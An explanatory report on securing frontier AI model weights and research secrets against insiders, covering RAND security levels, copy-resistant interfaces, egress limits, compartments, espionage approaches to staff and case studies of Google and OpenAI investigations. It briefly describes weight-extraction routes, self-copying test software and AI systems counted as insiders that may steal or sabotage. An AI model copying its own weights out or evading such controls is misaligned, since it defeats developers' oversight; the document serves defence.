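RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Part of the disagreement goes away if people with access can no longer copy the weights.

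Two-person control also fails if people can bypass it. RAND warns against features that let someone force a change through, and against leaving the underlying files open to direct editing. At level 4, changes to the code that guards the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them. The delay is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

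### Using the weights without being able to take them

Most people who work on a model only need to run, test or adjust it. RAND says that at level 3, even authorised users should access the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult.

The first type of interface to the model offers a few functions that the security team has checked. A member of the public can send text and get text back. A researcher fine-tuning the model can send data and get back the results and the signals needed for training, without seeing the weights.

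These functions need careful design. If a function returns one weight at a time, someone could call it until they had every weight. Researchers who can choose their own measure of the model's error could also extract the weights by designing a measure that reveals them.

The second kind lets researchers run any code but limits how much data comes out. The third lets them work freely on machines with no outside connection, in a room where nobody can bring in or remove a storage device. This third kind suits the most flexible research but is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

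Much current research software fits none of the three interfaces. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights. A developer that adopts these interfaces will have to rewrite some tools or move the work to an isolated room. This will probably inconvenience researchers who study model internals more than most.

At level 4, RAND adds confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the model's answer. Its experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. For level 5, RAND proposes a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device.

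RAND recommends that developers at level 3 test these defences by giving skilled outside testers an employee's login and seeing how far they get. At level 4, developers also run software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself out.

### How slow is slow enough?

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. If a one-terabyte model sits behind a connection that can send out only 1% of the model's size a year, copying all of it would take a century, and by then the model would be worthless.

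However, a thief may not need the whole file. Storing each weight less precisely can shrink a model several times over with little loss of performance, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the model's full size. On that assumption, the time needed to steal one falls from a century to ten years, and under the 5% limit at level 4 it would take two years.

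RAND's two examples of level 3 limits differ widely in strictness. One allows a server to send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is well below 1% of a terabyte. The other allows each researcher a gigabyte a month and covers perhaps 50 accounts.

One researcher with that quota would need more than eight years to take a tenth of a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could take it in two months. Fifty people are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who had infected their computers could use all their quotas. A developer should therefore limit the total that all accounts can take and divide it among the researchers.

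Experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and did serious harm to legitimate work. Either view can be right, depending on the setting.

Limiting outbound data to 5% of a one-terabyte model per year would allow about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of text. That might be tolerable for a single server used by a small research team. A data centre that serves the public sends out far more, so applying this limit to the whole building would shut the service down. The developer would have to keep copies of the model on separate servers, each with its own limit, or rely on other defences there.

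### Why insights need compartments

Interfaces and data limits do little to protect insights, which a developer can't confine to a few servers. A page of notes is small enough to get past a limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, dividing secret research into separate areas and giving each employee access only to the areas their work requires. This limits what an adversary gains from any one person and reduces the number of people who know everything.

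They illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret, unusually efficient training method:

- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary of how different data affect the method.
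- At level 3, a researcher cleared for the other project writes the summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two projects.
- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- At level 5, the teams work in separate buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other project.

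From level 2 onwards, Dr. Chen gets what she needs without learning the method, so an adversary who recruited her would get only the summary. This works because her question has a short answer that reveals little. But a researcher trying to find out why a training run failed may need the details that the other team wants to protect.

Compartments can reduce the average loss from compromised employees. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and ten important insights, and each researcher again has a 0.1% yearly chance of being compromised. If every researcher knows every insight, the developer has a 63% chance each year of losing all ten, for an average loss of 6.3. If it divides the researchers into ten groups of 100 and gives each group a different insight, the average loss falls to just under one.

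The chance of losing at least one insight is still 63%. Compartments reduce the damage from each compromised person, but only a shorter list or a lower rate of compromise makes the first loss less likely. If one of the ten insights is worth more than the other nine together, it should be shared with only a much smaller group.

### What separation costs researchers

AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartmentalization makes this harder. One team may unknowingly repeat another's failed experiment. Fewer colleagues can see each project, so fewer can spot mistakes or raise safety concerns about it.

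The burden rises steeply with each level. Level 2 mainly requires managers to share sensitive work less widely. At level 3, researchers can't use personal devices for this work or plug in a USB drive. Level 4 bans coding assistants that send data to an outside company, which would be a serious loss for programmers who now rely on them. At level 5, researchers can't do secret work from home, and anyone in one of the most sensitive compartments can't belong to a second.

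Level 2 looks worthwhile for almost any developer, since it costs little and ends every employee's access to every secret. Whether level 4 is worthwhile depends on how long an insight will stay valuable, because there is little point in reorganising a laboratory to protect something a rival will discover in three months.

### The argument inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff have argued about this trade-off for years, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some employees warned senior leaders and the board that security was too weak. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

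Much of the concern was about the company's shared code repository. Its size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material, so the repository has become less secure even if nobody has changed its permissions. The company also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That is less reassuring if employees discussed the design of the company's best model there. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, later sent some board members a memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

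Three people also told Reuters that employees often modified internal tools, including the enclosed systems for testing new models, without a security check. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly, has restricted access to sensitive work, and keeps its weights out of the shared repository. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

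The report relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms, but OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict their main point that most of its code was widely visible. The company also seems to be taking the problem more seriously. One source said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Neither account makes clear how many people can still open the shared repository.

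### Internal search assistants

Many companies now give staff an AI assistant that answers questions using internal documents, messages and calendars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these assistants may show people material they have no permission to see. This can happen when the assistant searches with its own broad permissions instead of those of the person asking.

Even when permissions are correct, an AI assistant can combine documents that are open to everyone and tell an insider who is meeting whom, where and when, as allegedly happened at OpenAI before the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan. This is linkage inside the company, using accurate data that the adversary doesn't have to buy. An adversary with one junior insider could use this information to choose a more valuable second one.

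The access review should therefore cover the assistant as well as the people:

- The assistant should see only what the person asking could open.
- Calendars, travel plans and staff records should be out of its reach by default, including for senior staff's own assistants.
- The developer should log questions, with limits on who can read the logs, because employees may ask about their health or their managers.
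- A tester with an ordinary new employee's account should ask it who can copy the weights and where those people will be next week.

Training an assistant on secret documents is riskier than letting it search them. A search tool can check permissions each time someone asks a question, but a trained model may reveal the documents' contents to anyone who uses it. Everyone with access to such a model should therefore count as having access to the documents.

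### What the developers promise about insiders

The leading developers' published frameworks for managing dangerous models contain much less about employees than RAND's studies do. In these frameworks, "insider" can include an AI system that acts against its developer, so a reference to insiders may not be only about employees.

When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required two people's authorisation and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. But the same month, it revised its policy so that the standard did not cover threats from insiders who worked for a state or who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights.

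The employees excluded from Anthropic's standard are the ones an adversary with compiled profiles would most want to find. Anthropic's controls may still stop some of them, but the standard didn't commit the company to stopping them. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in February 2026, so anyone relying on its protection should check whether it still excludes the same people.

OpenAI's commitment is broader and vaguer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's Preparedness Framework as calling for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. That wording doesn't exclude any employee, but it also doesn't specify a number of people or a rate of outgoing data that an outsider could check.

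Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security at roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Level 2 doesn't cover insider threats, so a model in the first group could meet the recommendation with no particular protection against Google's own staff. Google may well protect its models better than this.

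The law does little to fill these gaps. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing risks, but set no minimum standard for it. The European Union's code of practice does require the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by AI models.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access, and describe their monitoring and their defences against manipulation of staff. They recommend a confidential report, because a public one could help a malicious insider. With yearly numbers, a regulator could see whether an access list of 50 people had grown back to 200.

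## Training staff to report approaches and supporting them when they do

A developer may never learn that an adversary has approached an employee unless the employee reports it. Early in 2026, a woman started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and shared his interest in climbing. He turned down dinner, then met her again the next day near his hotel. He told Google's security team, which concluded that she was very probably a spy, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley*, an Italian account of a New York Times investigation.

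Few public cases come closer to showing an adversary using personal information to approach an AI developer's employee. But the engineer may have posted his home town and hobby online, in which case the woman would not have needed stolen or purchased records. The conclusion that she was a spy also comes from Google.

An employee's report of an approach lets the security team warn everyone else. If each employee has an independent 20% chance of reporting an approach, an adversary who approaches ten people has an 89% chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.8^10), but one whose profiles narrow the choice to one person faces only a 20% chance. Persuading more people to report therefore matters most against the best-informed adversaries.

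### What AI companies tell their staff

In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. The spy regularly brings a child along, makes small talk and asks about the employee's work. The Wall Street Journal described the training in an October 2026 article carried by Mint. OpenAI also warns staff about offers of money, people listening in cafes, and agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

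Some of OpenAI's practical advice protects information without making employees any harder to profile or approach.

| Advice | Step it interrupts | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Don't wear the company's logo outside the office | Working out who has access | Hides the employer from a stranger in a cafe, but not from someone with a list of staff |
| Use a screen filter on public transport | None | Stops a stranger from reading secrets over someone's shoulder |
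| Wipe whiteboards after meetings | None | Leaves less for a bribed cleaner to photograph |
| Watch for offers of money, friendship or romance | The approach | Helps the employee recognise it and report it |

None of this advice stops an adversary from gathering records, linking them or finding a motive. The logo rule is still worth having because it is easy to follow and may deter an opportunist.

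OpenAI gives its advice about whiteboards in case someone has compromised its kitchen or cleaning staff. Those workers need the same training and support as the researchers, because they will have little reason to report a bribe if the company treats them only as suspects.

OpenAI also tells employees about a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blond woman to his hotel room with Champagne, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. The story is memorable, but it may lead staff to expect equally obvious approaches and miss one like that of the woman at the gym, who talked about climbing.

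Key4biz reports that some companies have discussed keeping single men away from international conferences. This would harm people's careers because of their marital status and give them a reason to lie about it. It would also miss married employees, who may be easier to blackmail over an affair.

### What to do after an approach

Employees should report anything that feels wrong, without having to decide whether it was espionage. In October 2025 the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on security, published guidance for politicians and their staff. The UK government's *MI5 issues guidance on countering espionage and interference* encourages them to report suspicious interactions "however apparently minor". Waiting for proof is risky because, in the NPSA's words, "an apparently genuine interaction can transition into something more malign"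 (quoted in Professional Security's *Security guidance for Parliament*).

Most reports will turn out to be harmless. DCSA, which runs most US clearance investigations, receives about 30,000 reports of suspicious contacts a year and judges roughly one in seven credible (4,000 to 5,000), an official says in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. A security team that makes people feel foolish about false alarms will therefore soon stop getting the genuine reports too.

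A procedure based on official advice could work like this:

1. The employee stops sharing information and makes no promises. They don't investigate the stranger, pretend to cooperate, or pay a blackmailer.
2. They save messages, account names and phone numbers, and keep any gift. They write down when and where they met the person, what the person asked for, and what the person already knew about them.
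3. They contact a security officer by phone, email or a confidential hotline, preferably the same day. A second route bypasses the security team, in case the employee suspects someone in it.
4. The officer assesses the danger to the employee and their family before considering the danger to the company. The officer then agrees with the employee who else needs to know.
5. The officer warns other staff without identifying the person who reported, and later tells the employee what happened.

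The details the stranger already knew may help identify their source. For instance, if someone calls a number that the employee gave only to a dentist, the dentist's records may have leaked. The employee can also compare the details with their exposure audit. But knowing personal details doesn't prove that a stranger is genuine. The UK government warns its staff that attackers may know their daily habits and use them to make a message convincing.

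City Security Magazine's *Think before you link* describes British advice on handling suspicious contacts on professional networking sites, which is to recognise the fake profile, realise the threat, report it and remove the connection. Employees should save the conversation before removing the connection, because messages can be harder to recover afterwards.

The developer also has to decide how to handle the reports. According to official British guidance described in Professional Security, organisations should settle who can see them, how long to keep them, and what to do when someone mentions a worry informally but doesn't want to file a report. The guidance says that security may limit feedback, but that too little can be damaging. Even a short reply such as "we looked into it and you were right to tell us" is better than none.

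### When to involve the authorities

An employee in immediate danger should call the emergency services before calling the company. For other approaches that may involve a foreign state, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises American academics to tell their institution's security office and the local FBI field office. The same advice would suit an AI developer. Institutions that hold classified contracts must report suspicious contacts to the government.

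In Britain, people can report a suspected approach by a hostile state in confidence through the Anti-Terrorism Hotline, because counter-terrorism police also deal with such states. The UK government's *Guide to the National Security Act 2023 for Security Professionals* (2025) gives this advice to people such as bodyguards and security consultants, and warns them that reporting a client doesn't remove their own legal responsibility.

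An employee who has already accepted a consulting fee needs a lawyer before giving a full account to the police or the employer. Under the British Act, taking a benefit from a foreign intelligence service can be a crime even for someone who didn't know where it came from but reasonably should have. The developer can pay for the lawyer, but the lawyer must act for the employee, whose interests may differ from the company's.

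A developer shouldn't count on a quick response from the FBI. In many of its 56 field offices, counterintelligence squads have filled only 50% to 60% of their positions, according to five unnamed people quoted in NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026). The FBI calls this false and says its counterintelligence task forces have more than 1,500 people. Both accounts could be partly right, since the task forces include staff from other agencies. A security team should get to know a local agent before it needs one, and be able to protect an employee until the FBI responds.

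Employees can face physical danger. In October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Key4biz reports that investigators believe he acted on the Russian government's instructions, because of Palantir's support for Ukraine. An AI lab can pay for a hotel, better locks or a driver for a threatened employee, and help the family tell the children's school who may collect them. If the employee gets a new phone number, the police may want the old one to stay active so they can see further threats.

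### Why people hide debt and blackmail

An employee with a secret may fear the employer more than the blackmailer. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if she left the company, and a blackmailer wants one internal document. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she would lose her job if she reported the threat, an expected loss of $600,000. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would catch her if she handed over the document, an expected loss of $200,000. She would therefore expect to lose less by handing over the document and staying silent.

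She hasn't counted prison, the harm the document could do, or the blackmailer's next demand, but a frightened person may not count them either. If the developer could convince her that she had only a 5% chance of losing her job, the expected cost of disclosure would be $100,000. Shares that depend on keeping the job can therefore make employees more afraid to admit to a problem.

Shame also deters staff from reporting. An employee may be less afraid of dismissal than of colleagues learning about an affair or gambling debts. Someone whose relatives are under threat may fear that a report will reach the government making the threat, or that colleagues will start to suspect everyone from the same country.

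People with US security clearances often fear that admitting to mental health treatment will end their careers. Government figures suggest that this rarely happens. From 2012 to 2020, the Defense Department made about 97,000 clearance decisions that involved psychological conditions, and it denied or revoked a clearance on those grounds alone in 62 of them. An AI developer could publish similar figures on how many employees disclosed a problem and how many then lost their jobs, once it had enough cases that the figures wouldn't identify anyone.

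### What makes disclosure safe

A developer can promise in writing that it won't dismiss anyone merely for disclosing a debt, a relationship or a threat. The promise can't cover an employee who has already handed over secrets, but the developer can treat early disclosure as a strong reason for leniency. It shouldn't promise complete confidentiality, because it may have to act if someone's life or the model weights are in danger. It should explain these limits before the employee discloses anything.

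Sometimes the developer will need to reduce the employee's access for a while. This can protect the employee too, but it will feel like punishment if it affects pay, shares or promotion. The developer should guarantee that it won't affect any of these, set a date for reviewing the change, and give colleagues an ordinary explanation for it.

Financial help should come from an outside adviser who doesn't report individual cases to the company. Some people need a debt repayment plan, while others need a short loan to pay tax on shares they can't yet sell. The loan shouldn't become due as soon as the employee leaves, because that would create a new source of financial pressure. Contractors and support staff need the same help.

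An employer can do less for relatives abroad, since it can't make a foreign government leave them alone. It can pay for an immigration lawyer, help with the cost of moving, and put the employee in touch with the authorities and organisations that know the country. It should let the family decide whether publicity would help. It shouldn't phone the relatives itself, because officials may be listening and the call could confirm that the employee has asked for help.

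### Whether people report

Most evidence on reporting is about people reporting a colleague's behaviour rather than an approach made to them. In a British study of insider cases, two or three people close to the insider had typically noticed a change but not reported it, according to SyI Quarterly, a security industry magazine. NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment* states that its research and work with organisations often found that employees failed to report unusual behaviour or step in, though such behaviour often came before a harmful act or a welfare problem.

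Colleagues who didn't report warning signs before an insider's arrest may not have been careless. People search their memories for signs after an arrest, and many innocent employees also become withdrawn or start working late. In a 2003 study of US government workplaces, PERSEREC researchers found that people were willing to report an obvious security breach but reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or debts. Employees often saw no connection between these personal problems and national security, and didn't want to damage someone's career over them.

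There is a case for treating reports about a colleague as requests for help. The NPSA's *It's OK to Say* campaign supplies posters on which organisations can print their own reporting routes. Labs could give employees who are worried about a colleague a second route, to a welfare adviser who would involve the security team only if there were signs of an approach or a breach.

Evidence that people report being approached comes mainly from cases such as those of the Google engineer and the Tesla employee who reported a bribe. Those cases became public because someone spoke up, so they can't show what share of people stay silent.

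### What controlled studies of training found

The evidence gathered here includes no controlled study of training against personal approaches, so the nearest guide is research on phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month trial involving more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health.

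The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent everyone simulated phishing emails. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on a link saw a training page. The page was either general or specific to the email, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. Ho and colleagues also checked whether people clicked less often if they had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course.

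There was no significant link between how recently someone had taken the annual course and how often they clicked. The training pages did slightly better. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points below the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails.

The content of the email mattered much more. In the control group, fewer than 2% clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. More than half of all employees clicked on at least one link during the trial.

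The effect is weak partly because few people read the training. Staff closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the version, and completed the training in only 24%. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful than their colleagues to begin with.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of employees at another organisation, found that training worked by periodically reminding people of the threat, while its content had little effect. It attributed phishing failures to inattention rather than a lack of knowledge, even among the employees who were fooled most often.

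These results carry over only partly to personal approaches. People can click on a link in a second while distracted, whereas a false friend may work on an employee for months, leaving the employee time to reflect and ask for advice. But a reminder to check links does little for someone who is lonely or afraid for their parents. The hospital also measured whether people clicked, not whether they reported the email, and reporting is the main purpose of training against personal approaches.

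The large differences between emails probably do carry over. A message about holiday policy worked because staff cared about the subject, and personal data helps an adversary find a subject that a particular person cares about. A developer should therefore expect some well-trained employees to believe a good pretext. Short, regular reminders of whom to call seem a better use of time than a longer annual course, and OpenAI already sends some of its reminders through Slack.

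A developer can test whether reminders increase reporting by sending them to a random half of its staff, then having a fake recruiter message everyone and comparing how many people in each group report it. If reminders raised the reporting rate from 20% to 30%, a test with about 300 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer shouldn't test people with fake romances or threats, which would hurt them and damage the trust that reporting depends on.

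The number of real approaches that staff report is a poor measure of how well training works or how much danger they face. According to Key4biz, a member of Google's security team said that suspected romantic approaches had nearly doubled in a year, with many aimed at the AI division. The increase could mean that spies had become more active or that employees had become better at noticing them.

### Keeping whistleblowers and spies apart

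A programme that encourages staff to report suspicious behaviour can become a way to silence critics. A security team might treat a complaint as a sign of disloyalty, or a call to a regulator as a suspicious contact. The risk is greater at an AI developer because some of its critics are warning about security itself.

OpenAI employees who raised concerns about operational security argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company that punishes employees for raising such concerns loses some of its best information about its own weaknesses.

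OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had told him his security memo to the board was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't establish the company's motive, so someone independent should review such decisions before a company makes them.

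The main difference between whistleblowing and espionage is who receives the information and why. A whistleblower reveals suspected wrongdoing to someone who can stop it, and reveals no more than necessary, while a spy gives secrets to someone who wants to exploit them. Sending a regulator a document that contains a trade secret can still be whistleblowing, but sending model weights to a foreign government is not, even if the sender is protesting against a real problem. An employee who publishes a training method because they think everyone should have it is neither a whistleblower nor a spy, but may still have broken a contract or the law.

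California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, specifically protects some AI staff. Other laws protect more people but aren't designed for AI.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues |
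| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California generally | Suspected breaches of the law, to a public body or someone at the company with power to act |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone, including contractors | Trade secrets, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas; the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules |
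| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many agency workers | Suspected crimes, dangers to health and some other wrongdoing, if disclosure is in the public interest |

An engineer outside the safety teams who thinks the model weights are badly protected may fall outside SB 53's special protection. Poor security isn't always illegal, so California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, may not help either. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights. An engineer who reports that the company is breaking its plan is probably reporting a breach of the law, which section 1102.5 covers. Anyone considering this should speak to a lawyer first, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows them to do in confidence.

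SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures and to give the person who made the disclosure monthly updates. A developer should run this channel separately from the one for suspicious approaches, with different staff, and keep its records away from anyone who monitors employees. The rules for reporting approaches should state that nobody has to report contact with a regulator, a union or their own lawyer. An adversary could pretend to be a regulator, but employees can check by calling the agency's published number.

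The security team should never open a case on an employee solely because that person filed a complaint. If the team has other evidence against someone who recently raised a concern, an independent board member or outside lawyer should examine it before the team goes further. The board should also see how often employees who complain become suspects. If 2% of employees have filed complaints but 20% of security cases concern them, they are ten times as common among the suspects as in the workforce. That wouldn't prove retaliation, since a grievance can also be a motive for spying, but the board should have someone independent read those files.

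## Investigating a suspected insider

A staff report, a software alert or a chance discovery can make a developer suspect an employee. It then has to find out whether the suspicion is right, without alerting a spy or ruining an innocent person's career. The order of its steps matters, because confronting a suspect can prevent further access to data but also prompt the suspect to flee. In December 2015 Twitter confronted Ali Alzabarah about the user accounts he had accessed, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter the next day, according to the FBI's complaint against him.

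### The order of work

After a warning sign, the steps in an investigation are usually to check it discreetly, preserve evidence, restrict access, call the authorities and tell the people affected. The order changes in an emergency. If someone is copying model weights, the security team should cut the connection first and investigate afterwards.

| Step | What goes wrong if it comes too early | What goes wrong if it comes too late |
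|---|---|---|
| Discreet check of records the company already holds | The company opens a file on someone because of a rumour | The suspect keeps taking secrets |
| Preserving logs, footage and devices | The company copies private data about people who have done nothing | Systems delete old logs, or the suspect wipes a phone |
| Restricting access | The suspect notices, then destroys evidence or leaves the country | Each extra day adds to the loss |
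| Calling the authorities | The FBI receives an innocent person's name on thin evidence | The company may already have alerted the suspect or spoiled the evidence |
| Telling those affected | The news reaches the suspect, or harms the wrong person | People keep relying on secrets that a stranger may know |

The team should first check whether the employee was responsible for the flagged activity. When Hacktron's researchers used OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, any log of that activity would have shown the employees' names. An AI agent running under an engineer's login can also trigger an alert while the engineer is asleep. If the employee was responsible, the team should look for an ordinary reason, such as a new project, because most flags involve innocent people.

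At this stage, the check usually needs only an investigator, a lawyer and a senior manager from outside the employee's team. One of them should argue for the innocent explanation. They should set a date for closing the check if they find nothing.

To preserve evidence, the team copies logs, footage and storage devices before anyone examines them. It calculates a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records who has held the original. Without these steps, a defence lawyer can reasonably ask whether the company changed something. Suspects may also interfere with evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges against three engineers, including theft from Google and obstruction of justice, in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

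Restricting access is the hardest step to time, because an employee who suddenly loses a permission will wonder why. The team can make the restriction less obvious by reviewing a whole group's permissions at once, so that the suspect loses access along with several colleagues.

If the evidence suggests a crime, the developer should speak to the FBI before it interviews the employee. Agents can obtain phone and bank records that a company can't, and can arrest someone who is about to leave. But the developer then has little control over the timing or the publicity. If agents direct the company's searches, a court may treat those searches as government searches that need a warrant, so the company's lawyer should settle who does what.

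### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He took thousands of pages, for China's benefit, about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The pages would help someone build the machines that train a model, but they weren't model weights.

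Prosecutors described in the indictment how Google found out, but the verdict doesn't confirm every detail. They said Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. He copied the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved them as new files, which helped him avoid detection.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he was in China and uploaded more files to a second personal account. A Google investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and didn't plan to leave Google. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

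Google seems to have questioned Ding too early. It asked him to explain one upload it had caught before searching his full upload history, which would have shown a year of earlier copying. This gave him three weeks in which he knew Google was suspicious and still had access to its network.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China, so the badge records had wrongly placed him at the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

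Google could find the uploads only because it still had the logs, the oldest of which were 19 months old. A company that kept its logs for a year would have had no record of the first seven months of copying, and one that kept them for 90 days would have had a record of only the December uploads.

The charges also grew. In March 2024, prosecutors brought four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A later indictment, which the Justice Department (2025) called "merely an allegation", replaced those counts. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of economic espionage and 10 for each count of theft.

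### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had joined the company in July 2025, for nine days from the discovery of a recorder to his arrest, and apparently kept the investigation secret from him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*, the security team found the device on 30 September 2026 behind a television in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. Prosecutors believe he had put it there two days earlier.

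| Date in 2026 | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout September | Alfozan records dozens of conversations at OpenAI | Prosecutors' claim |
| 28 September | He hides the recorder in the conference room | Prosecutors' claim, without footage |
| 30 September | OpenAI finds the recorder | OpenAI's and prosecutors' account |
| Early October | A new camera films him checking behind the television | Prosecutors' claim |
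| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him | Agreed |
| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse denies bail | Court ruling |
| 27 October | A grand jury indicts him for intercepting conversations | Charge, to which he has pleaded not guilty |
| 24 November | Tse allows his release on a $1 million bond | Court ruling |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke the release | Request, with a hearing set for 3 December |

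Press accounts differ on some of these dates. The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026) gives both 8 and 9 October for the arrest, and court filings support 9 October. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says that footage from 5 October shows him planting the device. OpenAI had found the device by then, so the picture more likely shows him returning to check on it.

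OpenAI used its own AI product to identify him. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Alfozan had asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders met and where outside partners would meet. Someone had also used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to record sound and encrypt a memory card. Cameras had filmed him near the room at about the right time, but the room itself had no camera in late September.

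This evidence pointed to Alfozan but did not show that he had handled the device. An engineer may have good reasons to ask about meeting rooms or walk past one. OpenAI waited and put a camera in the room, and got footage of him looking behind the television, which is much harder to explain innocently.

Waiting was also risky. Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest. If he kept his usual access during those nine days, he could have recorded more meetings or copied more documents.

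### What the recordings suggest

OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the device. In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said a search of Alfozan's computer had found hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, along with AI-generated transcripts. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that the files were sorted by date and subject, and that he seems to have uploaded some to Dropbox. On 24 November, a prosecutor told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

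If the prosecutors' dates are right, most of the September recordings can't have come from the device behind the television, which was there for only the last few days of the month. Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A company that finds one recorder should search the other rooms before it estimates how much it has lost.

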